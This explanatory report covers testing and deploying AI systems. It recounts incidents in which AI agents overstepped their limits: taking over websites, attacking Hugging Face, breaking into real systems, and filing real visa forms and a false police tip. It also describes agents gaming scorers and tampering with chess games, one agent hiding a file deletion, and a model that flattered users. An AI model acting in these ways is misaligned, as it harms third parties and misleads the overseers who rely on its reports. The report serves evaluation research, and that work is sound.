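On 27 June, well before the attack, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity that staff traced to agents using a message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. METR also reports earlier incidents during training. The first signs therefore came from logs and alerts, and the people who saw them underestimated what the same behaviour could lead to.

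SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI agents took over a website, used it to collaborate on benchmarks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had already taken over a German website that spring and used it to exchange information about benchmarks. Independent researchers spotted this in August. Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers later found unauthorised activity on more websites by agents that appeared to be OpenAI's.

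OpenAI says in its technical report that the guardrails it uses in production would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. If so, customers' agents are less likely to do the same thing, and the incident is a poor guide to ordinary use. But the test ran without the full set of guardrails, so it can't confirm that they would have detected the attack.

### Anthropic's exercises, visa forms and a false police report

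After the Hugging Face attack became public, Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs. According to TechSpot, Anthropic found three incidents, spanning six runs, in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The task was again to find hidden text in a practice target. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet.

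Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This is a poor estimate of Claude's tendency to attack real systems, because it's unclear how many of the other runs offered the same opportunity. If only 60 runs in total had (an invented figure), the rate among them would be 10%.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed it, and Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them. This review found the same four incidents and no others that were as severe.

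Anthropic tested whether the models had acted this way because they thought everything was simulated. It edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, and Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. However, none of the models tried to hide what it had done or work with other agents, and some tried to stop the task. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

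Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published a month later, describes milder cases unrelated to a hacking exercise, in which models submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind a fee or access check, or bypassed limits on their own tools. It says the effects were minimal and does not name the organisations.

The New York Times, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), reported that Claude agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, explains that the agents did this after practice environments failed to load. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that agents filed one application in May and 19 in August, and that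 a different model reported an invented homicide through the Philadelphia police's website for unsolved cases.

Designers don't plan for obstacles like a broken practice page, and this one turned a harmless exercise into a real act. No published test seems to have covered this case beforehand. Testers could easily make the practice page fail, offer the agent a copy of the live site, and see whether it submits the form. The May application could have prompted such a test if anyone had noticed it in time.

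The delay before discovery varied from days to months:

| Incident | First known sign | Discovery or disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 enters a real system | January | Anthropic finds it in August |
| OpenAI agents take over a German website | Spring | Outside researchers spot it in August |
| Claude agents file visa applications | May | Anthropic tells officials in early October |
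| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Alert on 27 June, attack from 9 July | Hugging Face discloses it on 16 July, and OpenAI confirms its role on 21 July |

The attack discovered soonest was the one whose victim noticed it. In the Anthropic cases, the evidence remained in transcripts until somebody searched them. Rep. Casar's office complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not said whether anyone had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July. According to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), the October cases led the White House to demand that companies report such behaviour.

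Earlier tests had shown the general tendency. In a 2025 experiment that Ward describes, Palisade Research told models to win at chess against a program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88% of runs, and the older o1-preview tried to in 36%. Anyone who knew this could have predicted that agents would look for a way round ExploitGym's scorer, but it would have been much harder to predict that hundreds of them would organise to attack another company.

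Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The precaution is sensible, but without that access the evaluations can no longer show how an agent behaves on the live web.

### Building better tests

Each incident gives testers something specific to look for. Anthropic's alignment researchers argue that their own case studies, such as those of an agent altering records or hiding a code change, let evaluators measure similar failures and build safeguards against them.

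Grading can also be improved, since people and AI judges both miss cheats, especially in long transcripts. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants ways to cheat in ordinary programming tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. The benchmark also varies how much the instructions reveal about the cheat, to test whether a general warning stops agents from using tricks that the warning doesn't mention. The method reliably counts the use of planted cheats, but it may miss cheats that agents invent themselves, as the agents on the message board did.

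Outsiders can now compare models as well. The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of safety tests, in December 2026. Its cheating test measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary.

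| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences are too large to be mostly noise, and they show that an agent can be capable without cheating often. Smaller differences are less informative. For example, the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the tracker can't reliably distinguish it from a model a few points away. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

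### What a cheating rate predicts

A buyer can reasonably use the tracker to avoid the worst agents, but predicting how often an agent will cheat in the buyer's own work is much harder. The rate could be lower because many real tasks, unlike the 25 scenarios, offer no opportunity to cheat. It could also be higher because real tasks may be longer. A risk of 1 in 10,000 per step would lead to cheating in about 0.8% of 80-step runs, and in far more 5,000-step runs.

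The rate also depends on the instructions. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) had OpenAI's Astra play chess in what the prompt called an evaluation of "your ability". The model used a chess program in all 20 games and never disclosed it. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, the model played five games without the program and lost them all. Five games is a small sample, but the difference is large. Part of what looks like dishonesty may be a loose reading of an ambiguous rule. Adding a definition may help careful users, but most people don't attach definitions to their requests. Even with an ambiguous rule, an honest worker would have mentioned the chess program.

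It is less clear whether cheating on small tasks predicts dangerous behaviour on important ones. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that it does. Some evidence supports this view. According to Faisal, Anthropic published research in August showing that models which learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour, and the Hugging Face attack grew out of attempts to fool a scorer. But a low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because a model can get it by recognising the traps, as peralice suspected of Fable 5.2, and because none of the 25 scenarios can represent a thousand agents with a shared message board.

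Similar misbehaviour occurs in ordinary use. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by METR, had 44 cases of agents acting clearly against their users' intentions, 25 of which combined overreach with deception. Nobody knows how many tasks went well for each recorded incident, so the list can't show whether the rate a benchmark predicts is right.

For now, the claims about agents that developers can best support before release are narrow. They can give an upper limit on the rate of unauthorised acts for named kinds of task, up to a stated length, with stated permissions and a stated number of agents working together. They can also restrict the permissions. An agent on a machine with no route to the internet can't file a visa application, even if it cheats, and engineers can check for such a route before the agent starts. Anthropic's misconfigured exercises show what happens when nobody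 checks, and the ExploitGym agents show that engineers need to repeat the check while agents are working.

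## Can effects on users and society be known before release?

A model can pass every test described so far and still do harm. Suppose a job applicant asks it for a cover letter, and it writes a clear, honest one that suits the job. Any grader would approve that reply. But once most applicants send letters like it, employers can't tell from a letter who made an effort, and careful applicants lose a way to stand out. Grading more replies one at a time won't reveal this harm, because it comes from many applicants using the model.

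Harms like this can take months of use to appear, and they often depend on how many other people use the system. Institutions may also respond in ways that change how people use it. For example, if employers stop reading cover letters closely, applicants have even less reason to write their own. The harm can also reach people who never use the system, such as applicants who still write their own letters.

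### Why a randomised trial can miss the effect of a release

Researchers usually establish cause with a randomised trial. They give a treatment to a random half of the participants and later compare the two halves. This works only if one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome. Statisticians call such effects interference. Interference is negligible in a trial of headache pills, because one patient's pill doesn't affect another patient's headache. But job applicants compete with each other, so a tool that helps one of them can hurt the rest.

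In a hypothetical example, an employer always contacts four of the 50 applicants for a job. An applicant who uses an AI writing tool is three times as likely to hear back as one who doesn't.

| Who has the tool | Callback rate with the tool | Callback rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 8% |
| A random half | 12% | 4% |
| Everyone | 8% | – |

A trial that gives the tool to half of the applicants will find that it raises the callback rate by 8 percentage points. If everyone gets the tool, though, the callback rate stays at its original 8%. Applicants with the tool did have a real advantage in the trial, but half of it came from callbacks that the comparison group lost.

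More generally, let Y(z, s) be a person's average outcome, where z is 1 if that person has the tool and 0 otherwise, and s is the share of other people who have it. A trial measures Y(1, s) − Y(0, s), with the same s for both groups. The effect of a universal release is

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)] + [Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)]

The first bracket is the benefit of having the tool when everyone else has it. The second is the effect on a person without the tool when everyone else gets it. In the example, the brackets are about +5.3 and −5.3 points, so they cancel. An ordinary trial can't measure the second bracket, because both of its groups are in the same market.

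Interference can also arise without competition. Deseret News (2026) reports a World Happiness Report finding that, in a sample of American college students, most wished social media platforms did not exist but used them because others did. If one of these students quits for a trial, the result partly measures the effect of being left out, so it can't show how the students would feel if everyone quit.

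### What happened when AI wrote the applications

In April 2023, Freelancer.com, a large online marketplace for freelance work, added a tool that writes a cover letter for a given job in one click. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans could use it, and employers could not see who had used it. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) analysed over five million applications from the three months before the launch and the five months after. They measured how closely each letter's wording matched the job description, which they call tailoring.

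To estimate the effect on individuals, the researchers compared how results changed for workers with and without access to the tool. Access made letters more tailored and raised the chance of a callback by 0.38 percentage points, or about 5% of the original rate. The researchers call the callback result only suggestive, because it doesn't hold up if the two groups' trends could reasonably have differed without the tool. They also warn that the estimate may be affected by interference, where one worker's access changes other workers' results. They think these side effects on the market probably hit both groups about equally, in which case the estimate approximates a worker's own benefit from access. That would help a worker choose a membership plan, but it leaves out the tool's effect on the market.

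The market changed much more. Before the launch, employers clearly favoured tailored letters. Afterwards, the link between tailoring and callbacks was 52% weaker, and tailoring no longer predicted job offers. The link weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Some of the letters written without the tool probably came from ChatGPT, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 five weeks before the tool launched. Even so, people who wrote their own letters almost certainly benefited less from their effort than before, because employers could not reliably tell their letters from AI-written ones.

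Employers adapted by giving more weight to workers' reputation scores, which became 22% more predictive of callbacks. This may favour established workers over newcomers, who have no reputation yet, though the study didn't measure how newcomers fared.

These market results compare one market before and after the launch, with no similar market that lacked the tool, so they are weaker evidence of cause than a trial. The link weakened within a month of the launch, which supports the idea that the tool was a cause, but the continuing spread of GPT-4 could account for part of the change. It is harder to think of an explanation that doesn't involve AI writing.

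*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examined whether worse workers got the jobs as a result. It used data from the same platform to model how workers and employers behaved before AI writing tools spread. In that period, a letter one standard deviation more tailored than average improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the asking price by $26. The paper then simulated the same market with letters that carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, and the share of posted jobs that led to a hire fell by 1.5%.

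Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, job completion or wages over the five months after the launch. This is some evidence against the simulation, especially since the steady completion rate gives no sign that employers were getting much worse workers. However, workers had used the tool for only about a sixth of all applications, and Cui and colleagues call the result preliminary. The simulation also gives a reason to doubt that reputation scores would replace the lost information, since it estimates that everything else employers could see about workers, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

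There is good evidence that AI made cover letters less informative on this platform, including for people who did not use the platform's tool. The claim that more capable workers lose jobs as a result is still a forecast. Both studies cover short freelance jobs, where an employer can try someone out cheaply, so the consequences may be different for permanent jobs.

### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

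Interference is less of a problem for effects on a person's own mind, and researchers have tested these effects in several trials. The best known is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), in which a team from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The team randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, which combined three modes (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or free choice).

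People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the study lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat, so this is only a correlation. Someone going through a bad month might chat more and feel lonelier without either causing the other. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but every participant used a chatbot, so this doesn't show that chatbots help. The researchers suggest that holidays or the season might explain the change.

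The trial provides better evidence about differences between conditions. For instance, voice users finished slightly less lonely than text users who spent the same amount of time chatting. However, the voices also led people to chat for longer, and adjusting for time when the treatment has changed it can distort the comparison.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied how a model's effects on users develop over time. They adjusted the internal activity of an open model to make five versions, whose replies ranged from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 people to talk to one version once.

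At first, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Participants also became sadder about ending their conversations, especially with the warm versions, though most of this increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose access. Four weeks of use brought no detectable benefit to their mental or social health.

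A developer who relied on ratings of single conversations would therefore overestimate how much people like a warm model in the long run. Developers often train models on such ratings, and they contributed to the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 for flattering users.

Researchers can study how AI affects people who already use it by having them stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used a browser extension to block over 30 services.

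The 14-day group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the study ended. A drop of 0.10 standard deviations would move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The 14-day group also saw more people in person, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Their mood and broader well-being did not measurably change.

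This is the strongest of the three studies on whether ordinary use of AI causes loneliness, because the researchers randomised use itself. The effect is small, though, and the design has weaknesses. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group, but correcting for this gave similar results. Participants also knew which group they were in, which can affect how people answer questions about feelings.

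The effect was larger for people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but daily minutes of use made no difference. Early adopters may differ from other people in many ways, so this is only weak evidence that the effect builds up over years. If it does, a four-week trial of new users would miss most of it.

Interference also limits this trial. A participant who gives up AI can ask a colleague for a recipe or an idea, and the colleague can still use AI. The trial therefore can't show how lonely people would be if nobody had AI, or how people's habit of asking chatbots has affected the colleagues they used to ask.

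### Counting users in distress

The most serious harms are too rare for trials of this size to detect reliably. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With over 800 million weekly users (TechBriefly, 2025), these percentages represent about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning or intent.

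The estimates show that a very large number of people in crisis use ChatGPT, so its responses to them matter. But the estimates don't establish that ChatGPT caused any of the crises. In any group of 800 million people, some will have psychotic symptoms in a given week, and OpenAI published no rate for comparable people who don't use ChatGPT. It also didn't show whether symptoms began before or after people started using ChatGPT heavily.

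The counts are also uncertain. OpenAI acknowledges that its detection system must produce some false alarms to catch enough real cases. If it wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, the false alarms would amount to 0.05% of users, most of the 0.07% reported for psychosis and mania. The system could miss real cases too, because many people in distress never mention it to a chatbot.

OpenAI also reported that an update had cut unsatisfactory replies in such conversations by 65 to 80%. A developer can check this claim about the model's behaviour on a set of test conversations, but OpenAI's figures don't show whether fewer users came to harm.

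A trial to establish cause would have to be very large. If 0.07% of people show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a study of 981 people has about an even chance of including no cases that week. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, researchers would need about 34,000 people in each group, even if they could identify every case without error. They would also have to justify exposing people to something they suspected of causing psychosis.

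### AI companions and young people

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed young people in 16 countries in the summer of 2026. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93% of respondents had at least one close in-person friend, so most of the young people with AI companions must also have human friends.

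Lonely teenagers may turn to AI companions, the companions may make teenagers lonelier, or something else, such as an unhappy home, may cause both. The researchers say they can't distinguish these explanations with their data. Each participant answered the survey only once, so the results don't show whether the loneliness or the companion use came first.

*New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026) reports that the sample had 15,925 respondents aged 15 to 22, and that in 14 of the 16 countries they came from online panels that are not random samples of the population. The figure of one third is therefore approximate, though a separate survey by the Christian organisation Young Life gave a similar result. In that survey of 11 countries, more than a third of young people had an AI companion, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young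 people have an AI companion* (2026).

Surveying the same people twice provides better evidence. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) did this with users of companion chatbots. How intensively people used a chatbot at the first survey did not directly predict their well-being at the second. But people who had used one intensively tended to keep doing so, and those who did had slightly lower well-being. The second survey measured both continued use and well-being, so unhappiness may have kept people using the chatbot, rather than the reverse.

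The trials provide little evidence about teenagers. Fang and colleagues' participants were 40 years old on average, and Kirk and colleagues recruited only adults. Teenagers could well be more or less affected than adults, and researchers would struggle to justify assigning 15-year-olds to use an AI companion for a year when it might harm them.

### What developers can learn early

Some evidence about effects on users could be available before release. A four-week trial like Kirk and colleagues' can compare two chatbot personalities and show that one creates more attachment without any benefit to health. Developers could run such trials on unreleased models, which would delay release by a month. They could also run a year-long trial, but the model would probably be out of date by the end. The obstacle to measuring effects on individual adults before release is therefore mostly the time that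 trials take.

Effects that depend on how many people use a system need a different kind of test. One option is to release the system to everyone in one market and to nobody in a similar one. Freelancer.com, for example, could have offered its writing tool for all web programming jobs and for no marketing jobs. Any harm to competitors would have stayed inside the programming market, where researchers could have measured it. Such pilots work only if people and their habits don't move much between the markets. A general chatbot is hard to confine to one market because anyone with an internet connection can use it.

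A simulation can also estimate the effects of universal use in advance. Galdin and Silbert used only data from before AI writing tools were common, so in principle somebody could have made their forecast then. But they knew which question to ask because they had already seen cover letters lose their value. A simulation made in advance covers only the effects its designers have thought of, and its results depend on their assumptions about how employers will react.

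Developers can't know some of a system's effects on society until schools, courts and employers have adapted to it. By then the system may be too entrenched to change easily, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

### Why the baseline has to come first

Waiting until after release to measure an effect is only useful if someone recorded conditions beforehand. Cui and colleagues could measure the decline in tailored cover letters' influence on employers because Freelancer.com had kept letters, callbacks and offers from the months before its tool existed. With records only from launch day onward, they could have found that tailored letters had little influence, but not that this was new.

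Researchers need several measurements from before a system's release to estimate the existing trend. If teenagers were already getting lonelier every year, a further rise after the release wouldn't show that the system had caused it. Researchers also need a comparison group of people or places that the system reaches later or not at all.

Comparison groups for studying AI's effects on people are disappearing. Zhao and colleagues point out that trials that introduce people to AI get harder to run as there are fewer non-users. Taking AI away from existing users is a partial substitute, but a two-week break won't undo the effects of three years of use. People who still avoid AI are also increasingly unusual, so they are a poor guide to what users would have been like without it.

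The measurement method also has to stay the same. OpenAI warns that its future figures on users in distress may not be comparable with those from October 2025, because its definitions and tools keep changing. If the reported share of users with signs of psychosis doubled, outsiders could not tell whether more people were ill or the detector had improved. OpenAI could solve this by running the old and new detectors together for a while, or by keeping a protected sample of old conversations to grade again with the new detector.

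Researchers can no longer record a clean baseline for chatbots in general, but they can still record one for new features. Before giving a companion chatbot a new voice or a permanent memory, a developer can measure loneliness and time spent with friends among the people who will get the feature and some who won't get it until later.

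## What do staged rollouts reveal, and what do they miss?

In a staged rollout, a developer releases a new model or feature to successively larger groups of users, and at each stage decides whether to continue, stop or go back. Releasing it to only some users at first limits the damage if it turns out to be harmful.

### How a staged rollout works

A new chatbot model might go first to the developer's own staff and then to a group of trusted testers. Next, the developer sends a small share of ordinary traffic, say 1%, to the new model while the rest stays on the old one. If the developer assigns users to the two models at random and compares the results, this stage is an A/B test. After that, everyone gets the new model.

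Each stage of a rollout needs a measure, such as the share of replies that users report as harmful, and a threshold for stopping, such as a rise of a fifth in that share. The developer should set the threshold in advance, because people who are eager to launch can usually explain away a bad result afterwards. The developer also needs a way to reverse the rollout. For a chatbot, this usually means keeping the old model available so that engineers can return traffic to it.

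Reverting to the previous model stops further harm but doesn't undo harm already done, such as a user stopping a medicine on the new model's advice.

### What a stage can detect

Suppose a failure occurs in a fraction p of uses, and somebody notices a fraction d of the failures. Over n independent uses, the chance that the developer learns of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − pd)^n

The table applies this to a failure that occurs once in 10 million messages, using invented rollout stages for the illustrative service with a billion messages a day.

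| Stage | Messages | Every failure noticed | One in 10 noticed | One in 100 noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, two weeks | 1 million | 9.5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Trusted testers, two weeks | 5 million | 39% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1% of traffic, one week | 70 million | 99.9% | 50% | 7% |
| Everyone, one day | 1 billion | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

Finding a failure depends as much on whether people notice and report it as on how many messages they send. Staff who recognise every failure have a 9.5% chance of finding this failure in a million messages. If users report only one failure in 100, the developer has a 7% chance of finding it in 70 million messages. Users complain about rude replies, but few will complain about a false answer that sounds right.

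Extensive exposure can reveal little if nobody notices the failures, as an example from ordinary software shows. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it.

When a harm takes time to appear, the length of a stage matters as well as the number of users. If people join at a steady pace during a stage of length L, and the harm appears a time T after they start, only a fraction 1 − T/L of them will have used the system for long enough by the end. In a 28-day stage, a harm that takes 21 days can appear in at most a quarter of the users, and a harm that takes 30 days can't appear in any of them, however many people took part.

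### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is running a staged rollout with unusually explicit rules. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from pre-approved topical treatments and doesn't treat severe acne.

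ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's plan:

| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | One reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or a side effect | None given |

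ASCO AI in Oncology describes more frequent reviews, daily in the second stage and weekly in the third, but the state's account also gives weekly and monthly intervals.

To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. A company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

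By the rule of three, 100 prescriptions without an error would put the error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence, and 500 would put it below about 0.6%. If the physicians catch only half of the errors, the second bound rises to 1.2%. These bounds are probably low enough for mild acne, where most mistakes leave the patient using the wrong cream for a few weeks, but they would not be low enough for a drug that can stop someone's heart.

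A system can advance to the next stage without a clean record. If physicians would disagree with the system in 8% of all cases, it would still have about an 18% chance of reaching 95% agreement on the first 100 cases. A serious adverse event that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 61% chance of not occurring among 500 patients.

Slow side effects are even harder to rule out. Suppose one takes six weeks to appear, and the 500 patients join steadily over the minimum eight weeks. By the end, only 125 of them will have used their treatment for at least six weeks, so seeing no cases would bound the side effect's rate at 2.4% rather than 0.6%.

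Evidence also accumulates more slowly after the second stage. If Nolla wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month (an invented figure), physicians would check a sample of 100, and would need five months to check as many as they did in the second stage. An error that occurs in one prescription per 1,000 would appear in the sample about once every ten months. Reviewing every reported side effect catches some of the errors that sampling misses, but a patient whose treatment doesn't work may stop using the app without telling anyone.

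### What an earlier pilot taught Utah

Utah had already learned about designing stages from Doctronic, whose AI system renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the first five months, when physicians still reviewed every case. They agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended. When they didn't approve one, they asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate.

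The first figure falls below a 95% threshold and the second meets it, so setting a threshold also requires deciding how to count disagreements. The sample was small and the data came from Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review.

The state also now requires more evidence. Doctronic could originally move to the next stage after 250 prescriptions in total, with 191 drugs on its list. That averages little more than one prescription per drug, so the system could have handled some drugs badly without anyone finding out. Doctronic now needs 250 prescriptions for each group of medications. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

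About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But outside red-teamers had found possible weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately. Ordinary patients renewing prescriptions have no reason to look for such weaknesses, so their uneventful renewals were no evidence that the weaknesses didn't exist.

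A system can also change after a stage ends. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy researcher quoted by TechTarget, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor substantially changes a tool after its adoption and faces less scrutiny than it did at first. Utah has some protection against this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires every party to sign any amendment to the proposal, which contains the safety protocol.

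### The update that users liked

Exposing a model to more users doesn't help if the developer is measuring the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because of its sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version also fuelled users' anger and urged impulsive actions.

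The update had done well on OpenAI's fixed test sets, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the impressions of a few testers and launched the update.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, it had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

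A failure this common must have occurred many times during the A/B test. In the formula, p was high and n was large enough, but d was close to zero. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use, and flattery can improve all of these. The update had also added users' thumbs ratings as a training signal, so OpenAI was partly judging the model by the same kind of feedback that had shaped it. A longer test with more users would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

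The launch also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI initially assessed that together they had weakened the part of the training that kept sycophancy in check. Developers therefore can't rely on staging the parts of an update separately.

Being able to roll back the model limited the damage. OpenAI discovered the problem in a weekend, partly because people could see the flattery in a single conversation. A model that made its users slightly more dependent on it every week could have passed the same A/B test and stayed in service much longer.

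OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before launches and treat such problems as reasons to block a release, even if the A/B results look good. It also planned an optional "alpha" stage for users who want to give feedback early. These volunteers are not typical users, but they may be more likely to report that something seems wrong.

### Restricted releases in 2026

Some developers now release a model to a small group of organisations first. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking skills. In April 2026 it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them find and fix flaws before others had similarly capable tools.

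Finding flaws had previously been the slow part of securing software. Anthropic's main lesson from the first weeks with Mythos Preview was that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch the flaws that AI had found. Testing the model alone could not have shown this, because the delay came from the organisations that received the reports.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) points out that almost none of the reported flaws had been patched, and objects that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. The low number of patches is consistent with Anthropic's account of a bottleneck. Anthropic also had a good reason to withhold some details, since the software industry's convention is to wait 90 days before disclosing a flaw. But Schneier's complaint is reasonable, because outsiders could not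 tell from the company's summary how many of the findings were serious.

The partners' experience could not show how well the model would resist misuse, because they were using it to defend their own software. Anthropic planned to test new safeguards first on a less capable Claude Opus model. Mistakes do less harm on a weaker model, but attackers also have less reason to try hard to break its safeguards. The jailbreak that led to the government's restrictions on Fable 5 became known only after the model's public release.

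For security work, the restricted stage has become permanent. Since October 2026, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access to Anthropic's most capable models, with fewer blocks on hacking tasks. Access now depends on who the users are and what they do, as well as how long the model has been out.

Google's restricted stage for Gemini 4 Carbon was much shorter. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model on 28 October in *Gemini 4 Carbon* and emphasised its cybersecurity skills. Moon (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world* that Google gave it to cybersecurity companies first and released it widely on 10 November, 13 days after the announcement.

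Thirteen days of professional use can expose common faults and give defenders a short head start. But software makers conventionally get 90 days to fix a flaw, so they may not have had time to fix many of the flaws that Carbon found. Security companies' work also provides little evidence of how the model behaves with the consumers who got it in November.

### Who is missing from an early stage

Early users can differ from later ones in ways that affect how often a model fails. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one in 1,000 conversations with people in a mental health crisis. If such conversations are one in 100,000 among trusted testers but one in 1,000 among the public, the failure will be a hundred times as common after general release, even though the model hasn't changed.

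Sending a random 1% of traffic to the new model solves this problem for people who already use the service, but not for people who join because of the new model. For instance, a chatbot that gains a convincing voice may attract lonely people who never wanted to type to it.

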